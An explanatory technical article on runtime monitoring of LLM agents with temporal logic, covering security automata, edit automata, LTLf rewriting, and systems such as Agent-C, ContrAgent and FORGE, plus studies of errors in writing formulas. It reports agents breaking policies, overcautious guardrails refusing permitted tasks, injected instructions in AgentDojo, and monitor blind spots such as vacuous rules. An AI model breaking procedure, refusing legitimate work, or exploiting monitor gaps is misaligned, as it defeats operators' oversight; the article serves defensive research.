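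The freeze operator offers the same power in a different notation, provided that no two steps have the same time. A formula can store a time t and later return to it by looking for the earlier step whose time equals t. Let Same(t) stand for ∀x(Holds(x) ↔ O ↓u.(u = t ∧ Holds(x))), which means that the agent now holds exactly what it held at t. The rule about regaining permissions is then:

G ↓t. G(¬Same(t) → G ¬Same(t))

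The condition is that once the agent's permissions differ from those at time t, they never match those permissions again. This condition has the same structure as the rule about the confidential file, but Same(t) depends on two times, so the intermediate results are as large as they would be with explicit time variables.

One can also include times among the objects. *Temporal reference in linear tense logic* (2010) adds one axiom to first-order tense logic, which requires that at every time something satisfies a certain predicate then and at no later time. Ordinary variables can then refer to individual times, and "now" and "then" become definable. An agent's log usually contains such objects already, namely step numbers. If Current(n) is true only at step n, one can replace ↓t with ∀n(Current(n) → ...) and u = t with Current(n). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns runs that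 record only the permissions. It is probably the simplest remedy for engineers who control the log format.

The problem is easier for a program that monitors the agent than the theorem makes it look. With a few lines of ordinary code, the program can store a short fingerprint of each set of permissions and compare every new set with the stored ones. The information it has to store depends more on the rule than on the notation used to write the rule.

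| Rule | What a monitor must remember |
|---|---|
| never send a file after reading it | every file read so far |
| never refund a second account | the first account refunded |
| never send a file within 24 hours of reading it | the files read in the last 24 hours, with times |
| never regain an earlier set of permissions | every set held so far |

Even simple quantified rules can therefore need memory that keeps growing, whereas a propositional rule needs only a fixed number of bits.

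Decidability is a more serious problem. The set of valid formulas of full first-order temporal logic over discrete time is not recursively enumerable, so no program can list all of them, let alone decide which formulas are valid. This means no program can tell in general whether two quantified rules contradict each other, or whether a session can still end well, meaning that some continuation satisfies the formula. Monitors avoid this problem by restricting the formulas. To check G ∀x(Send(x) → ¬O Read(x)) over a fixed domain, a monitor only has to evaluate the part after G at each step, using past events. David Basin and colleagues have developed monitors for a *metric* version of the logic, whose operators can carry time limits such as "within 30 days".

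Quantifiers pose a further problem when the domain is infinite. A program checking a rule about "every message" would never finish if it tried all possible messages one by one. Garg and colleagues therefore require each quantifier to carry a restriction, as in ∀x(c → φ), where c is true of only finitely many things and the program can compute them from the log. Send(x) is a suitable restriction because an agent sends only finitely many files, whereas "the agent has not sent x" is true of infinitely many. Garg and colleagues use a check from logic programming to confirm in advance that a formula meets the requirement, and they prove that their algorithm always terminates on formulas that pass.

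Their algorithm also handles incomplete logs, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the rule as the log allows and returns a *residual* rule containing only the parts it could not yet check. Suppose an agent works on two servers and sends file f, but only the first server's log has arrived. If that log contains no read of f, the residual rule requires that the agent did not read f on the second server before sending it. Garg and colleagues prove that any extension of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual one.

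The algorithm is designed for audits after the fact. It can also run as a monitor that checks the rule at each relevant event, provided that the rule contains no future obligations or conditions that need human judgement, and that the program can access all relevant past logs. An agent's operator may find the last condition hard to meet, because a read from months ago can still matter.

Garg and colleagues applied the algorithm to HIPAA's 84 clauses on transmitting health information. It can handle the quantifiers in all of them, but many clauses contain conditions that a program cannot check, such as whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. The researchers estimate that the algorithm can check every condition automatically in 17 clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In each of the other 43, more than a fifth of the conditions need a human decision.

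## How is such a constraint enforced while an agent runs?

A program can enforce the rule about the confidential file by keeping track of two states. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost the same rule as an example long before language-model agents existed. He suggested that a system running downloaded code might prevent leaks by barring programs from sending messages after they have read files. He wrote the rule as a *security automaton*, which reads a run one step at a time and moves between states along labelled arrows:

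- The automaton starts in the state "no file read". Any step other than a file read leaves it there, and a file read takes it to "file read".
- In "file read", any step other than a send leaves it there. There is no arrow for a send.

When the automaton has no arrow for the next step, the monitor terminates the program before that step happens. In the five-step session from the first section, the automaton stays in "no file read" while the agent lists a folder and emails the supplier. It moves to "file read" at step 3, stays there at step 4, and has no arrow for the email at step 5.

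Schneider's automaton enforces the strict form of the rule, so its arrow labelled "file read" allows a step that both reads a file and sends a message. Changing that label to "file read and no send" enforces G(e → G ¬b) instead.

Schneider also worked out which rules such monitors can enforce at all. A monitor of this kind sees only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen, and all it can do is terminate the program. Any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

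1. The rule judges each run on its own, because the monitor cannot compare the run with others that the program might have produced.
2. If a run breaks the rule at some point, every continuation breaks it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps.

Together these conditions make the rule a safety property, so monitors that can only terminate a program enforce only safety properties. "Every request is eventually answered" fails the second condition, because a late answer repairs the violation. A ban on revealing anything about the file fails the first, because whether an email reveals something depends on what the agent would have written in other runs, where the file was different. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop such leaks enforce some stricter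 rule. The file rule is an example, since it also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the file.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any such monitor. For example, "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, but terminating a slow agent does not produce the answer in time.

Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so an organisation can add a rule about refunds without changing the one about the file.

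### Dropping and adding actions

Ending the session is a harsh response to one forbidden email. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and passes on a sequence that may be different. The paper distinguishes four kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it can do | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| truncation automaton | end the session | ends the session at the first email after a read |
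| suppression automaton | end the session or drop single actions | drops the email and lets the agent carry on |
| insertion automaton | end the session or add actions | sends a confirmation that the agent forgot |
| edit automaton | all of these | holds a refund until the agent has written the confirmation, then releases both |

Ligatti and colleagues required a good monitor to be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Soundness alone is too weak, since a monitor that discards every action is sound for any rule.

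The last row of the table shows how an edit automaton can enforce more than safety properties. "Every refund is followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the agent can still send the confirmation later. The monitor enforces it by holding each refund until the agent issues the confirmation, so no refund goes out without one. But an agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before it chooses the next. If the confirmation has to quote the refund's reference number, the agent cannot write it while the monitor holds the refund.

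For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter form of transparency called *precise enforcement*, in which the monitor lets each action of a valid run through before it processes the next. Holding actions back therefore seems useful mainly for actions like sending emails, where the agent's next step rarely depends on a reply.

Current systems for agents use most of these responses. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language of the same name, in which a broken rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. ContrAgent, the LTLf system from earlier sections, normally refuses only the offending call, but a rule can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or refer it to a human. It then tells the agent which rule it broke and, where possible, what to do first. The theory of edit automata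 doesn't cover this feedback, because it takes the program's intended actions as given, whereas an agent that reads the refusal may choose a different plan.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

Nobody has to draw the automaton by hand. A monitor can start from the formula and rewrite it after each step into a *residual* formula, which states what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the file rule, it needs only three instructions:

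- Replace e and b with "true" or "false", according to what happens at this step.
- Replace G φ with "φ, rewritten for this step, and G φ from the next step on".
- Simplify. For example, "true ∧ φ" becomes φ, "false ∧ φ" becomes false, and "false → φ" becomes true.

Let R stand for G(e → G ¬b), and take the run "c e c b", where c is a step with neither a read nor a message.

| Step | Event | Residual before | Residual after |
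|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | R | R |
| 2 | e | R | G ¬b ∧ R |
| 3 | c | G ¬b ∧ R | G ¬b ∧ R |
| 4 | b, proposed | G ¬b ∧ R | false |

At step 1, e is false, so e → G ¬b becomes true and only R remains. At step 2, e is true, so the monitor also has to rewrite G ¬b. No message goes out at this step, so ¬b becomes true, and G ¬b remains alongside R as a formula that must hold from the next step on. Step 3 changes nothing. At step 4, ¬b becomes false, and so does the whole formula.

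The monitor does this rewriting when the agent proposes the call at step 4, before the mail tool receives it. Since the result is "false", the software refuses the call, and the monitor returns to the residual it had after step 3. The run so far is "c e c", which satisfies the rule, and the agent can still do anything except send a message.

This works because the monitor can tell from the proposed call that b would be true. Other propositions, such as e, depend on a tool's result, since an ordinary search may return a confidential passage. The monitor can set e to true only when the result arrives, and it must do so before the agent's next call. Xiao and colleagues have ContrAgent check each result before the agent receives it.

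The residual does not grow with the session if the monitor also deletes duplicates. Otherwise, a second read would produce G ¬b ∧ G ¬b ∧ R. With duplicates deleted, only three residuals can occur: R, G ¬b ∧ R and "false". The first two correspond to Schneider's two states. The monitor therefore stores one short formula and does about the same work at each step, however long the session is.

When the session ends, any remaining G formula counts as satisfied, because no steps are left to violate it, and any remaining F formula counts as failed.

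Rewriting can be late to detect that a violation has become unavoidable. The file rule alone causes no delay, but suppose we add a second rule, G(e → F b), which requires a message after each read. After a read, the combined residual contains both G ¬b and F b. No continuation satisfies both, but the simplifications above do not detect this, so the monitor raises no alarm until a message is proposed or the session ends. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent's reports of permanent violations are always correct but may come late.

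### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take a different route. Their system, Agent-C, gives the rules and the session so far to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Its rule language has five main constructs. Forall and Exists are about single calls, and the other three relate two calls:

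- Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂): if the agent calls tool P and φ₁ is true, it must have called P′ earlier with φ₂ true.
- After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂): if the agent calls P and φ₁ is true, it must call P′ later with φ₂ true.
- Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂): at some point the agent calls P, and later P′, with both conditions true.

After is the one to be careful with, because it states a duty and not a ban. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, an agent that opens a file must later close the same file. Someone who writes After(read, True, send, True) for the file rule gets a rule that *requires* a message after every read. The ban is ¬Seq(read, True, send, True), "the agent never reads and later sends". Agent-C translates it into a first-order formula about positions in the run:

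¬∃t ∃t′(t < t′ ∧ the call at t is a read ∧ the call at t′ is a send)

Since t must be earlier than t′, this is again the strict form.

The conditions can refer to arguments, earlier results and the contents of a tool's database. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may look up an order only if it has already identified a user by email and the database lists that user as the order's owner.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of earlier calls and uses the solver to check whether any run that begins this way satisfies the rules. If none does, Agent-C refuses the call. Unlike the rewriting method, a solver can detect that G ¬b and F b contradict each other as soon as both apply. However, each query contains the whole session so far, though the solver reuses some of its earlier work. No program can answer such queries for every quantified formula, as the previous section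 explained, and Kamath and colleagues limit the solver to two minutes. Their algorithm accepts a call only if the solver finds a solution, so it refuses the call if the query times out.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can also discard the text of a rejected call and let the model continue from just before it. Commercial providers do not give the necessary access to token probabilities, so Agent-C prompts their models again for a whole new call. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second, with perfect compliance under both.

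The main tests used τ-bench, where an agent handles 115 retail and 50 airline requests from a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and *utility* is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the request. DynaGuard, one of the comparisons, is a language model that checks the agent's output against rules written in English.

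| Agent | Retail: conformance / utility | Airline: conformance / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guardrail | 37.7% / 25.5% | 35.3% / 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% / 9.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% / 37.4% | 79.3% / 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% | 100% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guardrail | 93.0% / 76.5% | 70.0% / 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% / 80.5% | 100% / 43.5% |
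| GPT-5, no guardrail | 91.9% / 71.0% | 71.3% / 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% / 73.6% | 100% / 42.8% |

A system that checks every call against its rules ought to score 100% on those rules, so the conformance results mainly confirm that the software works. Utility is more informative, because a guardrail could achieve full conformance by blocking everything. Agent-C raised utility, but part of its large gain on Qwen3-32B comes from the definition of utility, which gives no credit for a completed task if the agent broke the policy. Without a guardrail, the model could not have scored above 37.7% on retail however many requests it completed. The two stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

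Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves. They did not test AgentSpec or DynaGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 because, they said, neither guardrail can guarantee conformance, so it is unclear whether a simpler guardrail would have worked nearly as well with a strong model. Agent-C was also slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail.

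Enforcement matters more when the customer is trying to break the rules. Kamath and colleagues added 17 such tasks in each domain. In one, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17.

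### One set of rules for live and recorded sessions

ContrAgent states its rules as *contracts*, each a pair of LTLf formulas: an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption is true. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service fails, the report identifies the service, not the agent, as the cause. Before the rules are used, the software also checks whether they can all be satisfied together and lists the smallest groups of rules that conflict.

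One of the paper's examples, G(Call(a) → G ¬Call(m)), has exactly the form of the file rule. Here a is an anti-money-laundering check on a file and m is a change to the file. In another example, Xiao and colleagues want to require a new confirmation before the agent sends a message after reading untrusted content, but their formula is equivalent to ¬s W k, where s is the message and k the confirmation. Because this formula leaves out the reading, a single confirmation at the start of the session permits every later message. The liftable ban G(u → (¬s W k)), where u is "the agent reads untrusted content", would express the requirement.

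Two of the three researchers behind ContrAgent, including its first author, are from Sponsio Labs, the company whose software the system started from. All the results below are the developers' own.

The live enforcement experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks blocked. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested on 40 tasks per domain.

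| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare model, without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none (1.96 s in total) |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The bare model never saw the procedure, so its 32% does not reflect disobedience. ContrAgent is better compared with the prompt and the judge, which both made the agent safe largely by making it refuse too much. The prompt did worse as procedures grew, and with ten or more constraints the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. How well prompting works also depends on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success fell from 90% to 68%, because stopping a weak agent from breaking rules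 does not make it better at completing tasks.

A second test on the same benchmark gave weaker results. Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to recorded sessions from 23 models and caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test, the rules caught 55% of the 95 unsafe sessions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their rules do not cover, because better information about what had happened in the sessions would barely have helped. That makes the live test's 98% harder to explain. The rules raised false alarms on under 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models.

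With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, checking a call on SOPBench took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop, and 99% of checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. Most of the 0.135 seconds added per task must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably from the additional steps an agent takes after a refusal.

Recorded sessions from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, show why operators might also want to check finished work. The benchmark scores an agent by the final state of a database, so an agent can succeed while ignoring the required procedure. Xiao and colleagues turned 37 rules from the policy documents into formulas and checked 4,464 sessions against them. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not complete any task in the three domains four times without breaking a rule.

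That zero overstates the problem, because nearly all of it comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, Claude 3.7's scores for correct outcome and procedure together rise to 59%, 26% and 19%, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% for outcomes alone. Other violations matter more. In 46% of the telecom sessions that the benchmark counted as successes, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. GPT-4.1's score in the airline domain drops from 40% to 28% when procedure also counts.

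### What the rule languages can state

Several other rule languages for agents can express the file rule, but they keep the agent's history in different places.

| Language | The file rule | Where the history is |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger: send; check: has_read_file; enforce: stop | in the code behind has_read_file |
| patterns over traces | block a read followed by a send | in the recorded sequence of calls |
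| Datalog | Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a) | in recorded dependencies between events |
| LTLf | G(e → G ¬b) | in the residual formula |
| Agent-C | ¬Seq(read, True, send, True) | in the list of calls given to the solver |

An AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The language has no operator for "earlier" or "later". As the language is defined, the conditions in a rule about an action are evaluated on only the current state and the proposed action. A developer can write a condition as a Python function that searches the whole session, but then the temporal part of the rule is ordinary code, which can't be checked for conflicts the way formulas can.

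This hardly matters for many hazards. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, with rules such as "do not pour water onto anything that it would damage". The robot stopped carrying out dangerous instructions in all ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One can recognise most of these dangers from the current situation and the next action.

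Pattern rules, such as those in the open-source Invariant Guardrails, match sequences such as one call followed by another. "A read followed by a send" corresponds to F(e ∧ F b), the second section's formula for searching logs. According to Xiao and colleagues, these patterns have no formal semantics, so the handling of edge cases, such as a read and a send in the same step, depends on the software.

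Datalog is a rule language from database research. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called FORGE, which evaluates the rules before each action. In the table, ":-" means "if". An event has a secret if it is a sensitive input or if it depends on an event that has a secret. Because the second condition reuses the definition, the rule can follow a secret through any number of messages and tools.

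FORGE differs from LTLf most clearly when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the confidential file and a second agent then emails a supplier, and the two have had no contact, even through a shared tool. In a combined log, the email comes after the read, so G(e → G ¬b) forbids it. FORGE forbids an email only if the read *may have influenced* it, so it allows this one. For a single agent, the two approaches give nearly the same results, because anything the agent read earlier may have influenced what it writes now.

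Xiao and colleagues object that FORGE's rules can require something to happen before an action but not after it. This limits duties such as "confirm every refund", but not bans, since every LTL safety property has a backward-looking version.

ContrAgent's formulas have no quantifiers, though its propositions can use counters, as in "at most two transfers", and can compare an argument with a stored value. A rule about every file needs a variable, which both Agent-C and *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) support. VIGIL's main example requires an agent to validate each intermediate result before using it, and validating one result must not permit the use of another. Before each call, VIGIL replaces the variables with the actual objects in the session, which gives the solver a simpler formula without quantifiers. In its developers' own test on 152 labelled sessions, VIGIL found 95.8% of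 the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

These methods cannot handle every numerical rule. *SoK* (2026) points out that Boolean past-time LTL cannot limit an error *rate* over a moving window. Such a limit needs a language that can aggregate numbers.

A richer language also helps only if the log contains the information the rules refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this with MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. They wrote five general rules, including G ∀a(Destructive(a) → O Approved(a)), which requires an earlier approval for each destructive action, and applied them to recorded sessions from existing security benchmarks. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of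 the harmless sessions, including 79.2% of the harmless sessions in the banking tasks.

The cause was the lack of approvals in AgentDojo's logs, not the logic. Without them, O Approved(a) was always false, and the rule about destructive actions reduced to "no destructive actions". Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. A recorded approval can also make the rule miss an attack. In STAC, another of the benchmarks, which consists entirely of attacks, one agent called a confirmation tool before the harmful deletion. The rule counted that call as an approval, so it did not flag the deletion.

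## How can one tell that the formula says what was meant?

A program that enforces a formula applies it exactly as written, including any mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying such mistakes (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made an error while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it.

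### How people misread LTL

The study consisted of four surveys over two years. Students on a university logic course took three of them, and 29 researchers, mostly from formal methods, took the other. The first survey, with 90 students, was used to find good questions. The later ones asked people to decide whether a run satisfies a formula, and to translate formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The sentences were simple, such as descriptions of a panel with three lights. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

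| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a formula is harder than reading one, and the author of a safety rule has to write one. The most common error in writing formulas was a missing "always", which occurred on every question in every round and in about a third of the wrong formulas written by the 57 students. Greenman and colleagues give the example of G(x → y) where the correct answer was G(x → G y). If y is ¬b, the incorrect formula is the file rule without its inner G.

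Several other errors bear on the file rule. When asked to express "the red light is on in exactly one state", fifteen students and at least two researchers expected F to pick out the *first* red state. They wrote formulas like F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which lets the light go on and off many times before it stays off. Someone who reads F this way would accept F e → F(e ∧ G ¬b) as the file rule, although it allows messages between two reads. Others assumed that the "then" part of a conditional applies to the next step, which would make G(e → G ¬b) look like the strict form. About half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven people who thought aloud mistook U for W.

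Eighteen of the students' wrong answers were correct formulas for a reasonable but unintended reading of the English, such as taking "blue will turn on" to mean a switch from off to on.

Agent sessions end, so errors about finite runs matter too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed two classes of students who had just studied LTLf and the attendees of a research symposium on it. The students got 21% and 25% of the written formulas wrong and the attendees 34%, though the comparison is unfair to the attendees because the researchers squeezed that survey into a conference. The most common error the study could classify was requiring too many or too few steps. One respondent said that G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) means the run must have at least three states. No finite run with a red light satisfies it, because each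 red light requires another one two steps later. The survey found 31 errors of this kind and only 15 involving "always", so people who know the logic seem to misjudge the end of the run more often than they misuse "always".

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a free online tutor. About 254 people answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% of them wrong. Assuming an unstated "always" accounted for 29% of the errors. The 29% figure is hard to interpret because the tutor builds its wrong options from known errors and gives learners more of whatever they got wrong before.

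None of these surveys gave people a real system to specify or encouraged them to use software to check their answers. Software would probably have helped, but Greenman and colleagues point out that the check will still pass if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

### How well language models translate rules

An organisation can also ask a language model to write the formula. The model's formula can be *well-formed*, meaning that software can parse it, and still have the wrong meaning. Researchers usually test the meaning by checking whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula, which means that both are true of exactly the same runs.

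*LTLGuard* (2026) describes a method that constrains the output of small open models to LTL's grammar and shows the models relevant examples. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that also repairs faulty output, and compares it with general models. Both find that formulas are grammatical much more often than they express the intended meaning.

| Test | Model | Well-formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
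| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B, unaided | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B, full method | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B, best version | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |

The last row shows that a formula can pass automatic checks and still have the wrong meaning. Of that system's outputs, 86.2% were well-formed, satisfiable (true of at least one run) and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. So at most about a third of the formulas that passed all three checks were correct.

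*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were correct. That benchmark, *Planetarium* (2024), asks models to describe planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), not in temporal logic. The problems come from three standard domains, such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o's descriptions looked valid in 94.4% of cases but were correct in only 24.8%. Dantas and colleagues attribute the 34.2% to the best model trained specially for the task. These figures support the general point that valid syntax is little evidence of correctness, but they do not measure how often models get temporal rules like G(e → G ¬b) wrong.

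Results for LTL itself vary widely with the material. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It identified the atomic propositions well but often combined them incorrectly, especially when the English left the timing implicit. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get longer and nest more temporal operators, while the length of the English text matters less consistently. The file rule is short and needs only two nested operators, so a model should do better on it than on the average aerospace requirement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

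*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more optimistic, calling the accuracy of current models practically significant. But some of the formulas in its test looked plausible and were true even when the requirement was violated. One requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often formalized only the rule about talking or only the rule about listening.

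Scores can also be too high because the test leaves out the hard part. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) observes that translation systems are nearly perfect on older benchmarks, which test the logical structure but not whether a system can connect the propositions to a new setting. For an agent, making that connection means identifying which tool calls count as "sending a message outside".

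For rules about tool calls, Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate English into Agent-C's rule language, but the paper's own example rules show how easily a detail gets lost. A retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer "by email or name+zip" before any task, but the example rule for looking up an order accepts only identification by email, so it would reject a customer who had correctly given a name and zip code. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule for it, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, checks whether the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card" but does not require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. An invented gift card therefore passes unless the refund tool checks this itself.

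### Vacuous truth

G(e → G ¬b) is true of every run in which e is never true. This is usually what is intended, since an agent that never opens the confidential file may send what it likes. But suppose the tool is named read_file and the rule's author typed readfile. The monitor then never sets e to true, so every session satisfies the rule and the compliance report shows 100%, even if an agent reads the file and emails it to a competitor.

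A formula that is true only because part of it never comes into play is *vacuously* true. The standard check replaces a part of the formula with whichever of "true" and "false" makes the whole hardest to satisfy, then evaluates it again. If the formula is still true, that part made no difference. For the file rule, two replacements are useful:

- With "false" in place of G ¬b, the rule becomes G(e → false), which is equivalent to G ¬e. If this is true, no read registered.
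- With "true" in place of e, the rule becomes G G ¬b, which is equivalent to G ¬b. If this is true, no message registered.

A run therefore satisfies the rule non-vacuously when it contains both a read and a message, and every message comes before the first read. The shortest such run is "b e", and the first four steps of the example session also qualify.

A single vacuous session is not a problem, because most sessions do not involve the file. The check becomes informative over a whole log. If e has not been true once in three months, either nobody opened the file or the trigger is broken, and someone should find out which. With a model of the system, one can instead use the CTL formula EF e to check whether any path reaches a read.

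Checks on the formula alone cannot find the misspelling, because G(e → G ¬b) is still satisfiable and non-trivial, and only the link between e and the log is broken. If the name of a read or send tool is misspelt, the rule no longer detects violations. In the version where a human can lift the ban, a misspelt release event keeps the ban in force after it has been lifted, and users will soon complain.

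### Checking the file rule

It is best for the rule's author to write down a few short runs and decide which ones the rule should allow before turning to the formula. In the table, c again stands for a step with neither a read nor a message.

| Run | Verdict wanted | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| c e b | violation | no outer "always" |
| e c b | violation | no inner "always" |
| b e | allowed | a ban that also covers messages before the read |
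| e b e | violation | F taken to pick the first read |
| e | allowed | a strong "next" that requires another step |
| e and b in one step | violation | a ban that starts one step late |

The last run tests the formula and also forces the author to decide whether "after" includes the step in which the read happens. A program can evaluate a formula on six short runs almost instantly, and colleagues who know no logic can review the verdicts.

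However, a finite list of runs never pins down a formula. Consider a ban that lasts only for the step of the read and the two steps after it:

G(e → (¬b ∧ Xw(¬b ∧ Xw ¬b)))

This formula gives the intended verdict on all six runs because none is long enough to show the difference. A list can also be wrong if its author misunderstood the requirement, since they may mark as allowed a run that the organisation wanted to forbid.

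One can get past the first limit by having software search for a run that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes how. The program first tries all runs up to some short length. If the two formulas agree on all of them, it can translate each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. It then simulates the two automata side by side and searches for a run that only one accepts. A person says whether that run should be allowed, and either answer eliminates one candidate.

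The shortest run that separates the file rule from the three-step ban is "e c c b", which violates only the file rule. For G(e → G ¬b) and the strict form, the program returns a single step with both a read and a message, or nothing if its input specifies that the log never contains such a step.

The candidates can come from several people or models translating the same English rule independently, or from the tutor's list of errors. Prasad and colleagues turn each known misunderstanding into a rewriting rule, such as "delete a G" or "replace G with F". Deleting either G from the file rule gives e → G ¬b or G(e → ¬b), two of the near misses discussed earlier. The comparison fails when all candidates share the same mistake. If five models all omit the inner G, no run distinguishes their formulas, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the formula is correct.

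Translating the formula back into English helps to check it, because people make fewer errors in that direction than when translating English into logic. The translation is useful only if it mentions steps. "Once the agent reads the file, it never sends a message" just repeats the original wording. A more useful translation is "if the agent reads the file at some step, it sends no message at that step or any later one", which a reader can compare with what the organisation wanted. Translating G(e → ¬b) in the same style gives "if the agent reads the file at some step, it sends no message at that step", which makes it clear that this formula allows messages at later steps.

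The person who wrote the formula should not be the only one to translate it back into English. Greenman and colleagues found that people who write formulas tend to leave out an "always", while people who read formulas tend to add one that isn't there. Someone who wrote G(e → ¬b) for the file rule may therefore add the missing "always" when reading it back and not notice the mistake. A colleague or a model that has not seen the original English is a better reader. A program that translates symbol by symbol never adds anything, but its output can be nearly unreadable. For example, the tutor renders F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

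The next step is to check the rules together for contradictions. Two rules contradict each other if no run satisfies both, so one joins all the rules with "and" and uses a solver to test whether the result is satisfiable. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), this problem is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, so very large rule sets can be too hard for a solver, but a handful of short rules should not be.

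The plain test can miss conflicts because of vacuity. The file rule conflicts with G(e → F b), the duty from the previous section to send a message after each read, yet the pair passes because every run without a read satisfies both. The pair fails once F e, "the file is read at some point", is added. It seems sensible to repeat the test for each rule with its trigger added, and once more with a full description of an ordinary working session, in case the rules are consistent but leave the agent unable to do its job. A solver also treats every combination of propositions as possible unless its input excludes some. If the only way to read the file also sends a notification outside, the rules forbid every read, but the solver will miss this without a formula linking the two events.

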